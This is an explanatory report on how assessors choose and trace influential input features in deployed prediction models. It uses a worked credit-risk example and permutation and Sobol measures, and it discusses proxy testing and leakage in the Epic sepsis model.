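# Identifying critical input features in deployed models and tracing their influence on predictions

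## Inputs, predictions and what influence means

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI models to turn information about a case into a prediction: an applicant's income and debts into a risk of default, a scan into a probable diagnosis, a written prompt into a reply. Some of that information affects the prediction far more than the rest. An assessor (anyone who examines a model for safety or soundness) needs to know which pieces these are and how each affects the prediction, because a model can predict well while relying on the wrong information, such as a zip code that stands in for ethnicity or a figure that the bank will stop collecting next year. A critical input is one that an assessor has decided to trace, document and monitor because of its influence on the model or the harm it could cause.

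A model is a function f that takes a list of values and returns an output, which in the simplest case is a single number such as a probability. Each value is an input feature, or "input" for short, such as a column in a table, a region of an image or a passage of a prompt. An internal feature, by contrast, is a pattern inside a neural network that stands for some concept. "Prediction" has a wider meaning here than in everyday speech. ISO/IEC (2022), the AI vocabulary of two international standards bodies, defines it as the primary output of an AI system given input data, and notes that it need not concern the future. A translation therefore counts as a prediction, and so does a diagnosis of last week's power failure. A decision based on a prediction is separate from it. For example, a model may predict a default risk of 0.50, and the lender must still decide whether to refuse the loan.

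### Who examines a model, and what they call an explanation

Assessors may be validators inside the organisation that runs the model, outside auditors or a regulator's own reviewers. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect for Canada's banks and insurers in May 2027, calls for a review independent of the model's developers and allows either internal reviewers or objective third parties to do it. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge", which it describes as critical analysis by people with the expertise to do it, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get the model changed. Internal audit generally checks that this process is rigorous, without repeating the validation. The US guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

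Regulators want models to be "explainable", and sometimes "interpretable", but they define these terms differently. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, collects the definitions used by financial authorities. US agencies define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The paper itself uses explainability for why a model produced an output, and interpretability for how it got there, meaning how far a person can understand its inner workings. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, instead uses explainability for "how", and interpretability for "why" and what the output means to the user.

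A rule that demands an interpretable model could therefore require an understandable mechanism under one definition and a sensible account of the output under the other. ISO/IEC (2025), a technical specification, describes the field's terminology as inconsistent and groups everything under "explainability", the property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The audience matters because an auditor and a refused applicant will not comprehend the same things. Measurements of influence are most directly useful under the US agencies' definition. They can help to explain models whose workings nobody can follow, which include most large neural networks.

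### Three questions about what matters

Someone who asks which inputs matter may be asking what the model's output depends on, what its accuracy depends on, or what causes the outcome in the world. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can all differ.

Suppose a card company predicts which customers will stop paying. Its model takes two inputs: whether the company sent the customer a payment reminder in the past year, and whether the customer signed up at night. The predicted risk is 0.10 without a reminder and 0.70 with one, and a night-time sign-up adds 0.02 in either case. The company flags everyone above 0.50. Suppose also that customers stop paying because they lose their jobs, which the company does not record, and that the reminders change nobody's behaviour.

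The output depends on both inputs, since changing either one changes the predicted risk. The share of customers the company flags correctly depends only on the reminder, because the 0.02 from sign-up time never moves anyone across the flagging threshold. A finer measure of accuracy that scored the probabilities themselves could also depend on sign-up time, so a question about accuracy needs to specify the measure. Neither input causes default. Job loss leads first to a late payment and a reminder, and later to default. If the company stopped sending reminders, its predicted risks would fall, but just as many customers would default.

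An assessor who suspects that a model uses a forbidden input needs to know how that input affects the model's output. A developer deciding whether to pay for a data source needs to know how it affects accuracy. Anyone who wants fewer defaults needs to know what causes them, which can't be learned from the model alone. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for crediting a prediction to its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that most such methods compute associations. Interpreting the results as causes requires assumptions about how the data arose. People rarely state these assumptions, and the assumptions hold even less often.

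Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make a related distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* An applicant whom a bank has refused wants to know what that bank's model did, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist who trains a model to find the genes behind a drug response has no special interest in that model, because many others would fit the data equally well. In that case, the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither kind of explanation is right in general. This seems correct, but the assessor must still say which kind they are presenting.

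In this report, influence means how much a model's output depends on an input, under a stated way of changing or removing that input. How the input is changed or removed matters more than it appears to, even in a very small model.

### A credit model with three recorded inputs

A lender predicts the risk that an applicant will default with the formula

f = 0.05 + 0.10L + 0.15D + 0.20LD

where L is 1 for an applicant with low income and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 for an applicant with high debt and 0 otherwise. The last term applies only to people with both. Low income therefore adds 0.10 to the risk of someone without high debt and 0.30 to the risk of someone with it. The lender also records M, which is 1 if the applicant has recently moved house. M is not in the formula, but in the lender's data it always equals L. L and D are independent, and each is 1 half the time, so there are four kinds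 of applicant in equal numbers.

| Low income (L) | High debt (D) | Recent move (M) | Predicted risk | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 25% |

We assume f gives the true default rate, so exactly half the people in the bottom row default. We want to explain the prediction for an applicant from that row, who has L = D = M = 1 and a predicted risk of 0.50.

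The output depends only on L and D, so changing M in an applicant's file would not change the prediction. But M and L always match in the data. Recent movers default at a rate of 0.325 and everyone else at 0.125, the same rates as for applicants with and without low income. If the lender lost its income column, it could use M instead and predict exactly as well. The data also cannot show whether low income, moving house or a common cause of both leads to default.

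*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two types of association between an input and the outcome. The association is unconditional if knowing the input alone improves a prediction, and conditional if the input still improves a prediction when the other inputs are already known. M has an unconditional association but no conditional one. An input can also have only a conditional association. For example, if the outcome is 1 when two fair coin flips differ and 0 otherwise, knowing one flip doesn't help predict it, but knowing both determines it. Ewald and colleagues point out that a single importance score can reveal at most one type of association at a time, so a ranking is hard to use if it doesn't state which type it measures.

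### One case, all cases, and the baseline

An attribution is a number that credits part of one prediction to one input. Importance summarizes an input's influence over many predictions. The two can differ widely. If one applicant in a thousand has a past bankruptcy, that input may determine the applicant's prediction but have little influence on average across the whole population. Validators and regulators mostly want the overall picture, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe, while a customer wants an explanation of one decision.

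Explaining one decision also requires a baseline, the reference input or population against which the prediction is compared. The applicant's risk of 0.50 is 0.45 above that of someone with neither low income nor high debt, and 0.275 above the average of 0.225 for all applicants. It is 0.35 above that of someone with low income but not high debt, and income accounts for none of this gap because both people have low income. All three comparisons are correct. The assessor chooses which gap to explain, and Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide that gap among the inputs.

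Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines: a row of zeros, the population mean, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the data type, such as a blurred copy of an image or a paraphrase of a sentence. A row of zeros is easy to program but often makes no sense as an input. It describes a real group of applicants in the credit model, but no living patient has a blood pressure of zero.

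### Correlated inputs and proxies

To measure an input's influence, a method has to remove it, and there are two main ways to do that. The method can replace the input with values from other cases and leave the rest unchanged, or it can treat the input as unknown and average the model's output over cases that match on the inputs that remain known. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent, which L and M are not. Suppose an assessor knows only that an applicant has M = 1. Under replacement, the expected output stays at 0.225 because f does not use M. Under matching, it rises to 0.325 because every applicant with M = 1 also has L = 1, so M is credited with influence on the output.

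Chen and colleagues produced this effect with real records by training a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input. Its Shapley value was zero when computed by replacement but nonzero when computed by matching, because it correlates with inputs that the model does use. The nonzero value looks like an error if the question is what the model computes, but Chen and colleagues suggest it could help an assessor detect that a model depends implicitly on a sensitive attribute its developers deliberately left out.

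A weakness of replacement is that it creates cases nobody has seen, such as a low-income applicant who has not moved. This does no harm with f, but Ewald and colleagues construct a model where it does. Two inputs are always identical, the model's output is the first minus the second, and the outcome is unrelated to both. On real data the output is always zero. Shuffling only the first input makes the output vary, which triples the expected squared error from 1 to 3. A score based on that rise in error would rank the input as important, though it carries no information about the outcome. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for such scores, concludes more generally that they measure a model's reliance on an input under one particular intervention, not statistical dependence in general.

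Correlation between inputs can also put the wrong ones at the top of a ranking. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) describes a simulation that scored the inputs to random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees, using a common measure built into the trees. Inputs with a real effect scored highest when all inputs were independent or equally correlated, but when the correlations were uneven, inputs that were pure noise scored highest on average over 1,000 runs.

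Correlation becomes a legal matter when an input is a proxy, meaning that it carries information about something the model is not supposed to use. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) discuss redlining, in which lenders excluded race from housing-loan decisions but used zip codes, which are strongly linked to race in a segregated city. Replacing race with noise shows no effect, because the zip code still carries information about race. Removing both inputs removes too much, because the zip code may also contain legitimate information. The researchers instead change the other inputs as little as possible until nobody could predict race from them, then measure how much the model's accuracy falls. They call this drop the indirect influence of race.

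Suppose M were a legally protected characteristic. The lender could truthfully say that its formula omits M, even though L would still be a perfect proxy for it. To hide M by this method, an assessor would also have to remove all information about L, so the indirect influence of M would include everything that low income contributes to the model's accuracy. That figure would be correct, but it would not show whether the lender was discriminating against movers or basing its decisions on income. Settling that question requires a judgement about which uses of income are acceptable, and measuring f cannot provide one.

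### What an assessor can get at

Some methods need the model's internals, such as its formula or the numbers inside a neural network. Others need only its outputs. Adler and colleagues designed their method for auditors who can only submit cases to a model and see its predictions. Even firms that use the models are often in this position. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology from a bank, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

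How much the access matters is easy to see with a second lender, whose formula has M wherever the first has L:

g = 0.05 + 0.10M + 0.15D + 0.20MD

For every applicant in the data, f and g give the same risk. An assessor who has only a log of past predictions cannot tell which formula produced them, however long the log is. An assessor who can submit invented cases needs only one counterfactual, which is the same case run through the model again with an input changed. If the assessor sets M to 0 for the applicant with low income and high debt, f still returns 0.50 but g returns 0.20. An assessor who has the formula does not need a test, but access to the parameters is less useful for a network with billions of them, because they are hard to interpret.

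The distinction matters in practice when L and M differ. If the lender starts to serve well-paid people who move often for work, f will predict a risk of 0.05 for those without high debt, and g will predict 0.15.

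## How assessors choose which inputs to examine

An assessor can test every input of the three-column credit model in an afternoon, but most deployed models have far more inputs. There are 66 in the current version of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Its developers started from 900 candidates. Assessors can't trace dozens of inputs in equal depth, so they list everything the model takes in, group the inputs that measure the same thing, screen the groups quickly and then choose which inputs to trace.

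### From an inventory to a shortlist

*Appendix B-Trees* (2022), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), describes what an inventory should contain. It guides US state regulators who review car and home insurance prices set with tree-based models such as random forests. For each data source, the regulator gets a list of every data element the model uses. The regulator also asks how the insurer handled missing values and how it checked that outside data had no obvious correlation with protected classes (groups covered by discrimination law).

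Some inputs are calculated from other inputs. An insurer may buy a credit score or household score from a vendor and feed it to its own model as a single number. NAIC tells regulators to obtain the vendor's name, the version of the score and the variables behind it, and to review the scoring model in the same way as the main one. Otherwise, an input that a firm deliberately left out can affect the model through the vendor's score without anyone noticing. Suppose the lender in the credit example replaced its income column with a vendor's "stability score", which the vendor calculated from recent house moves. M would then determine the score without appearing in the lender's own list of inputs.

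An input can also enter a model twice, once as its own column and once as part of a score bought from a vendor. If an assessor changes only the column, the test can miss much of the input's influence. The assessor also has to recalculate the score, which usually requires the vendor's help.

Grouping deals with a different distortion. Suppose a lender trained a tree-based model on L, D and M, and half of the trees used L while the other half used M. The two columns are identical, so the choice would not affect accuracy, but each would get only about half the credit that income would get if it appeared in one column, and both could drop off a shortlist. Changing L and M together restores the full credit. It also avoids testing the model on applicants whose L and M differ, since there are none in the data.

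An assessor can find such groups with a correlation matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of inputs moves together. NAIC suggests including the variables inside purchased scores. Because the matrix only compares pairs, it can miss an input that several others jointly reproduce, as income and monthly debt payments reproduce a debt-to-income ratio, so someone also has to read the input definitions.

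Assessors screen the inputs by giving each group a rough importance score, for example by shuffling the group's values among applicants and recording how much the model's error rises. Screening takes little computation and helps find the inputs that the model depends on most, but it is a poor way to decide which ones to ignore.

### Four kinds of input that deserve a closer look

NAIC asks insurers to show, for each variable, that the model's average prediction makes sense compared with the average outcome. Regulators would ideally check every variable, but they may not have time, so item B.4.b of the appendix names four kinds they should include: those with high importance, those with low importance, those with no intuitive relationship to losses, and possible proxies for a protected class. An assessor who read only the top of an importance ranking would reliably find only the first kind.

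A high ranking shows that the model depends heavily on an input, but not whether the model handles it correctly. Suppose one of the lender's branches recorded every applicant's debt as high. The debt input, D, would still rank as important. Someone would discover the mistake only by comparing predictions with outcomes and finding that applicants recorded as having high debt defaulted less often than the model predicted.

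An input with low importance may contribute nothing, in which case the firm can drop it and stop depending on a data feed that might break. It may also be an input, like a past bankruptcy, that strongly affects predictions for a few people. NAIC warns that correlation with other variables can lower a variable's score even when it interacts with them to identify a distinct group of risks. To tell these cases apart, an assessor can look at the largest change the input makes to any single prediction as well as the average change.

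NAIC gives the hypothetical example of an insurer using murder or theft data to predict wind damage, a link that makes no obvious sense. The crime figures might rank high because they happen to identify exposed coastal towns, or because of a coincidence in the years the insurer sampled. The ranking would look the same either way, but a model that relied on the coincidence would fail once it ended. Regulators should therefore ask for a rational explanation, but not for proof of causation, which is impractical according to the appendix. Some strange relationships are real, so such inputs need scrutiny but should not be removed automatically.

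Proxies are harder to find, because the protected characteristic is usually not among the model's inputs. A ranking would show how much the credit model depends on L, but not that L identifies every recent mover.

### Testing whether an input is a proxy

An assessor who has records of the protected characteristic can try to predict it from the model's inputs. If M were protected, L would predict it perfectly, while D would do no better than chance. The assessor should also test inputs in combination, because some, like the two coin flips, are informative only together.

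Success in this test shows that information about the characteristic is available to the model, but not that the model uses it. With dozens of inputs, some success is almost inevitable. The assessor therefore also needs to check what a suspect input adds with the legitimate inputs held fixed.

Suppose a lender is thinking of asking applicants whether they have a prepaid phone. Consider only applicants with the same income and the same debt, half of whom belong to a protected group. In the group, 80% have prepaid phones, compared with 20% of everyone else, so the phone identifies group membership correctly 80% of the time. Suppose also that group members default at a rate of 0.30 and others at 0.10, whatever phone they have. The default rates by phone are then:

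prepaid: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26

not prepaid: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14

The phone predicts default only because it indicates group membership. It still seems to help when income and debt are held fixed, but the difference of 0.12 disappears when the assessor also compares people within the same group. An assessor who held only income and debt fixed might have approved the phone as a legitimate input.

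This test needs data on the protected characteristic, which many firms do not record, and estimating it introduces errors. The test also needs variation within groups. In the credit data, every recent mover has low income, so assessors cannot compare movers with different incomes, and more data of the same kind would not help.

The choice of legitimate inputs also matters. If the assessor counts income as legitimate, the test correctly shows that M adds nothing to the second lender's predictions, but L goes untested. For most real inputs, the difference would shrink within groups without disappearing, so the assessor would still have to judge whether the remainder is acceptable.

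### Starting from the harm

Safety engineers often work backwards from an outcome they want to prevent to its possible causes. For a model, this means choosing a harmful output and asking, for each input, whether a wrong, missing or manipulated value could produce it.

Suppose the lender most wants to avoid lending to people who cannot repay. The applicant with low income and high debt has a predicted risk of 0.50. That prediction falls to 0.15 if the applicant hides the debts, or if the debt figure is missing and the software treats blanks as zeros. Under the second lender's formula, g, the applicant could also lower the prediction to 0.20 by hiding a recent move. Both lenders should therefore trace D, and the second should also trace M and find out how it verifies addresses.

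*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. Engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and write safety requirements for risks that are too high. The researchers studied a neural network that uses 25 inputs to predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. Removing the breathing tube too early can force doctors to reinsert it urgently, and removing it too late prolongs the risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement was therefore that predictions be timely.

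The safety case used a ranking of inputs by their attributions, averaged over the whole dataset. The top five were the level of sedation, the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. These agreed with a checklist that doctors use and with clinicians' judgement. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, as expected.

Another result from Jia and colleagues shows why an assessor might trace the hazard back to particular inputs, although they do not do so themselves. For a patient whom the model scored at 0.93, where any score above 0.5 means staying on the ventilator, they searched for similar records that would reverse the prediction. All three records they present included a successful breathing trial where the original had no result, and that input was not in the top five. A trial result entered in the wrong patient's file could therefore help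 cause a premature removal. However, each reversal also required at least four other changes, and one patient provides only weak evidence.

A computer can do part of this search. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, look for the case where a model differs most from a reference model that people already consider safe. If h is the model under review and r is the reference, then in their case studies

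maximum deviation = max |h(x) − r(x)| over all x in C

where x is a complete set of inputs. The reference can be an established credit score, a simple model that experts have approved, or a version that has been in use for years. C, the certification set, contains every case the model might conceivably meet, however improbable, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

In the credit example, with f as r and g as h, the maximum deviation depends heavily on the choice of C. It is zero if C contains only the four kinds of applicant in the data, but 0.30 if C contains all eight combinations of L, D and M. The deviation of 0.30 occurs when debt is high and L and M differ. This location is as useful as the size of the deviation because it shows the assessor which inputs to examine.

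Wei and colleagues tried this on US income data, comparing a decision tree with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Capital losses contributed most to the largest deviation. As the researchers widened C, the search settled on losses between 1,598 and 1,759, where the curve had a strange dip. The dip may have been an artifact, since people who report capital losses usually have high incomes.

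In a simulated mortgage case, the new model favoured applicants who had requested preapproval, even when their debt-to-income ratio was above 52% and the reference model predicted a low probability of approval. For other applicants, the reference model was too crude. It assigned the same approval probability, 0.652, to a varied group that the new model distinguished sensibly. A large deviation between the models is therefore a reason to investigate, and the investigation may lead assessors to improve the reference model.

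The method is exact and fast for single decision trees and for models that add up separate curves. For large collections of trees, it can give upper and lower bounds. If the assessor can only submit cases and see predictions, the search may take many queries and still miss the worst case.

### The Epic sepsis model and the doctors' suspicions

Some inputs predict an outcome well because they record part of it or somebody's reaction to it, which is known as leakage. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, is a well-documented example. Epic described a model with 50 variables, including lab results, vital signs and medication orders, in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The medication orders included antibiotics, which doctors order when they suspect an infection. Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as when a clinician intervened,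 according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The most dangerous output is a low score for a patient whose sepsis nobody has noticed. Assessors who start from that harm can see that antibiotic orders don't help identify that patient, because nobody has ordered any yet. An importance ranking would probably have made antibiotic orders look like an excellent input.

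The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan, researchers found a value of 0.63 when they tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

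Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They used 77,582 hospitalizations at one medical center between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each hospitalization, they took the highest score up to a cutoff, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which suggests that a clinician already suspected sepsis. For comparison, they built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders.

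| Scores included | AUROC, Epic version 1 | AUROC, model without clinicians' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 0.51 |

At the earliest cutoff, Epic's model did no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so the model was often flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

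Kamran and colleagues hypothesize that the antibiotic input was responsible, but their experiment does not prove it. The comparison model also got worse at the earliest cutoff, by 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's, partly because early predictions are based on less data. A direct test would have required running Epic's model without the antibiotic input, which they did not do.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic now recommended training it on each hospital's own data, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported that Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis.

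The new version predicts sepsis much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, they found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before the first order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version's AUROC fell by at most 0.03 at any site. More than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

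The definition of the outcome still depends partly on doctors' suspicion, however. The consensus criteria, as Wong and colleagues applied them, count an infection only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed would not appear in the data as a case, so no study of this design can measure how well the model finds such patients.

The result also depends on which scores assessors count. In 31,951 hospitalizations, Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but only 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. They tested the version that Epic had not adapted to local patients. Wong and colleagues tested adapted models, which scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on a similar prediction-by-prediction measure.

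### The assessor's own prejudices

When assessors choose inputs by expected harm, their own assumptions can lead them to miss inputs that matter. An assessor who associates fraud with immigrants may examine nationality and address closely but never look at job title. Checking a ranking against expert opinion has a similar problem. If doctors share a mistaken belief about which patients need treatment, a model trained on their decisions may reproduce the error, and the doctors will then find its ranking reassuring. A reference model can also contain such assumptions, as the mortgage example showed.

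Assessors who choose inputs only by their measured average influence can miss rare inputs where an error can do serious harm. Suppose a model that recommends a drug uses an allergy warning that applies to one patient in 10,000 and lowers that patient's score for the drug by 0.60. Averaged over all patients, the warning's influence is 0.00006. If the day of admission changes every patient's score by 0.01, its average influence is more than 160 times larger, although an error in the allergy record could kill someone and an error in the day probably would not.

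Ranking inputs by their largest effect on any one patient would put the allergy warning first without anyone having to judge harm. But the test data would have to include a patient with the allergy, and a random sample of 5,000 patients would more likely than not include none. The size of an effect also doesn't measure its harm, because a change of 0.60 matters less in a model that schedules reminders than in one that chooses drugs.

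The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on expected harm alone. Assessors still have reason to consider harm, because leaving out a necessary input can let a dangerous error go undetected, whereas examining an unnecessary one takes some hours of work. They can limit the effect of their prejudices by using concerns about harm only to add inputs to the list, never to remove inputs chosen by measurement. It also helps if several people, including some affected by the model's decisions, write down the harms they fear before anyone sees the ranking. Finally, assessors can examine a few of the remaining inputs at random for some indication of what both approaches missed.

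## Measuring an input's influence across all predictions

Once assessors have a shortlist, they can measure how much the model depends on each input across the whole population. The common measures give different numbers for the same model because they remove the input in different ways. The credit-model results below use squared error, which is the squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise), averaged over applicants. The lender's formula has an error of 0.146 before any input is removed. The error can't reach zero because the lender can't know which applicants will default, even when the predicted probabilities are correct.

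### Shuffling an input

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when an input stops carrying information. The assessor records the error on a set of cases, preferably ones the model did not train on. They then shuffle one column, so that each case gets another case's value, and run the model again:

importance of input j = error with input j shuffled − original error

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001, but it works for any model and requires no retraining. Because each shuffle is random, *xplainfi* recommends averaging the results of several shuffles.

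When the lender shuffles L, half the applicants receive a value different from their own. A wrong value changes the predicted risk by 0.10 for people without high debt and by 0.30 for people with it. The squares of these changes average 0.05, and since half the applicants are affected, the error rises by 0.025. For D, the changes are 0.15 and 0.35, and the same calculation gives 0.036. M scores 0 because the formula does not use it.

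These averages can hide large differences between cases. The figure of 0.025 for low income averages 0.005 for applicants without high debt and 0.045 for applicants with it. *LUCID* (2026), which proposes a score for each individual case, gives a more extreme example with three independent inputs. The model returns the first input if the third is positive, and otherwise returns the second. The three inputs have equal importance when averaged over all cases, but in each case either the first or the second has no influence.

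### Dropping an input and retraining

An assessor can instead delete the column, train a new model without it and compare the errors:

importance of input j = error of the model retrained without j − original error

Without L, the new model uses M and predicts exactly as well, so L scores 0. M also scores 0. Without D, the new model can only predict the average risk for each income group, and its error rises by 0.018.

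That is half of D's score under permutation. Applicants without low income have true risks of 0.05 and 0.20. The retrained model predicts 0.125 for all of them, so it is always off by 0.075. With D shuffled, the old model is right half the time and off by 0.15 the other half, which doubles the expected squared error. A retrained model can adjust to the missing information, whereas the old model uses the shuffled values as if they were real.

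Retraining takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, and it reveals little about the model already in use. An assessor who saw only the score of 0 for L might wrongly tell a regulator that income did not affect the lender's decisions. The lender could, however, correctly conclude that it could stop collecting income data without losing accuracy.

### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation keeps the existing model but swaps an input's values only between cases that match on the other inputs. It measures how much the model relies on information that the other inputs do not contain. In the credit data, applicants with the same D and M also have the same L, so swapping changes nothing and L scores 0. D is independent of the other inputs and keeps its score of 0.036.

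Real cases rarely match on dozens of inputs, so software usually has to estimate how each input is distributed given the rest. The assessor can also match on only some of the inputs, which the paper on *xplainfi* calls relative feature importance. The paper treats ordinary and conditional permutation as the two extremes of this method. Matching on debt alone would restore L's score of 0.025.

### Shares of variance

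Sobol indices, which come from the study of computer simulations, measure how much each input contributes to the variance of the model's predictions. They don't require outcomes, which is useful to a lender that must wait years to find out who defaults. There are two common versions:

main effect of j = Var(E[f | input j])

total effect of j = E[Var(f | all inputs except j)]

The main effect of input j is the variance in the model's predictions that remains after averaging over all the other inputs. Its total effect is the average variance left when every other input is known, which includes input j's interactions with the other inputs. Assessors often divide both by the total variance to get shares.

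The credit model's predictions have a variance of 0.028. If the lender recorded only L and D, their main effects would be 0.010 and 0.016, and their interaction would account for the remaining 0.0025. Their total effects would be 0.0125 and 0.018. Adding M to the records changes these results, even though the formula stays the same. Because M determines L, M gets a main effect of 0.010 and the total effect of L drops to 0.

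*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that conditional permutation gives exactly twice the total effect for a perfect predictor under squared error. The same relation holds in the credit model because f gives the true default rates.

### Scores built into tree software

A decision tree divides cases by one condition at a time, such as whether the applicant has high debt. Each split makes the outcomes within the resulting groups more alike. Tree software adds up the reductions in error from every split that uses an input and reports the sum as that input's importance, often called "mean decrease in impurity".

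A tree trained on the credit data would split on debt first, because that reduces the error most, by 0.016. It would then split both branches on low income, reducing the error by a further 0.013. A tree that split on income first would make identical predictions, but 0.010 of the reduction would be attributed to income and 0.018 to debt. If a tree used M in place of L, the reduction from income would be attributed to M.

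These scores need no extra computation, but they describe how training went, not how well the model predicts new cases. They also favour inputs with many possible split points (Foote and Krizanc, 2025, *TRIP*). An exact income has thousands of possible cut-offs, while a yes-or-no input has only one, so income has more chances to look useful by accident.

| Measure | L | D | M | Question it answers |
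|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0 | How much worse would this model do if the input became random? |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0.036 | 0 | How much does this model rely on what only this input reveals? |
| Drop and retrain | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | How much accuracy would the lender lose without the input? |
| Sobol main effect | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.010 | How much do average predictions vary with the input? |
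| Sobol total effect | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | How much do predictions still vary when all other inputs are known? |
| Tree splits (D, then L) | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0 | How much did splits on the input reduce error in training? |

Another common score averages the size of an input's Shapley values over many cases. Assessors should be careful with significance tests for any of these scores. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) notes that standard t-tests are invalid for both conditional permutation and drop-and-retrain.

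### Curves that show direction and shape

None of these scores reveals whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. To find out, an assessor can take one case, set the input to a range of values in turn and plot the model's output. This gives an individual curve, also called an individual conditional expectation curve. A partial dependence curve is the average of the individual curves:

PD(x) = average over all cases of f, with input j set to x

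In the credit model, partial dependence on low income rises from 0.125 to 0.325. But the individual curves rise by either 0.10 or 0.30, depending on debt, so no individual's curve rises by the average of 0.20. If an input raised the risk for half the population and lowered it by the same amount for the rest, partial dependence would be flat even though permutation importance could be high. Plotting some individual curves alongside the average helps reveal these differences.

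Partial dependence sets the input to the same value for every case, however implausible. If a model uses income and rent, part of the curve will show tenants of the cheapest rooms earning €200,000 a year. Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu introduced in 2020, avoid most of this. The assessor divides income into narrow intervals and takes only the people whose income falls in each one. For those people, the assessor sets income to the bottom and then the top of the interval, and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up the changes gives the curve:

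ALE(x) = sum, over the intervals up to x, of the average change in f across each interval

ALE curves can mislead in a different way, because each part of the curve describes different people. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs that are always equal in the data. For any one case, the prediction changes in a straight line as the first input rises and the second stays fixed. The ALE curve bends upwards because cases with a higher first input also have a higher second input. A reader could mistake the bend for an effect that accelerates for everyone. A yes-or-no input also can't be divided into narrow intervals, so switching L from 0 to 1 still creates a low-income applicant who has not moved.

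### Testing a model on cases that never occur

The main criticism of permutation is that, like other forms of replacement, it creates impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values runs the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The problem is especially clear when one input is calculated from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a density input that astronomers calculate from the size, width and length of a light flash. Shuffling density alone produces flashes with contradictory measurements, just as shuffling a debt-to-income ratio would in loan files.

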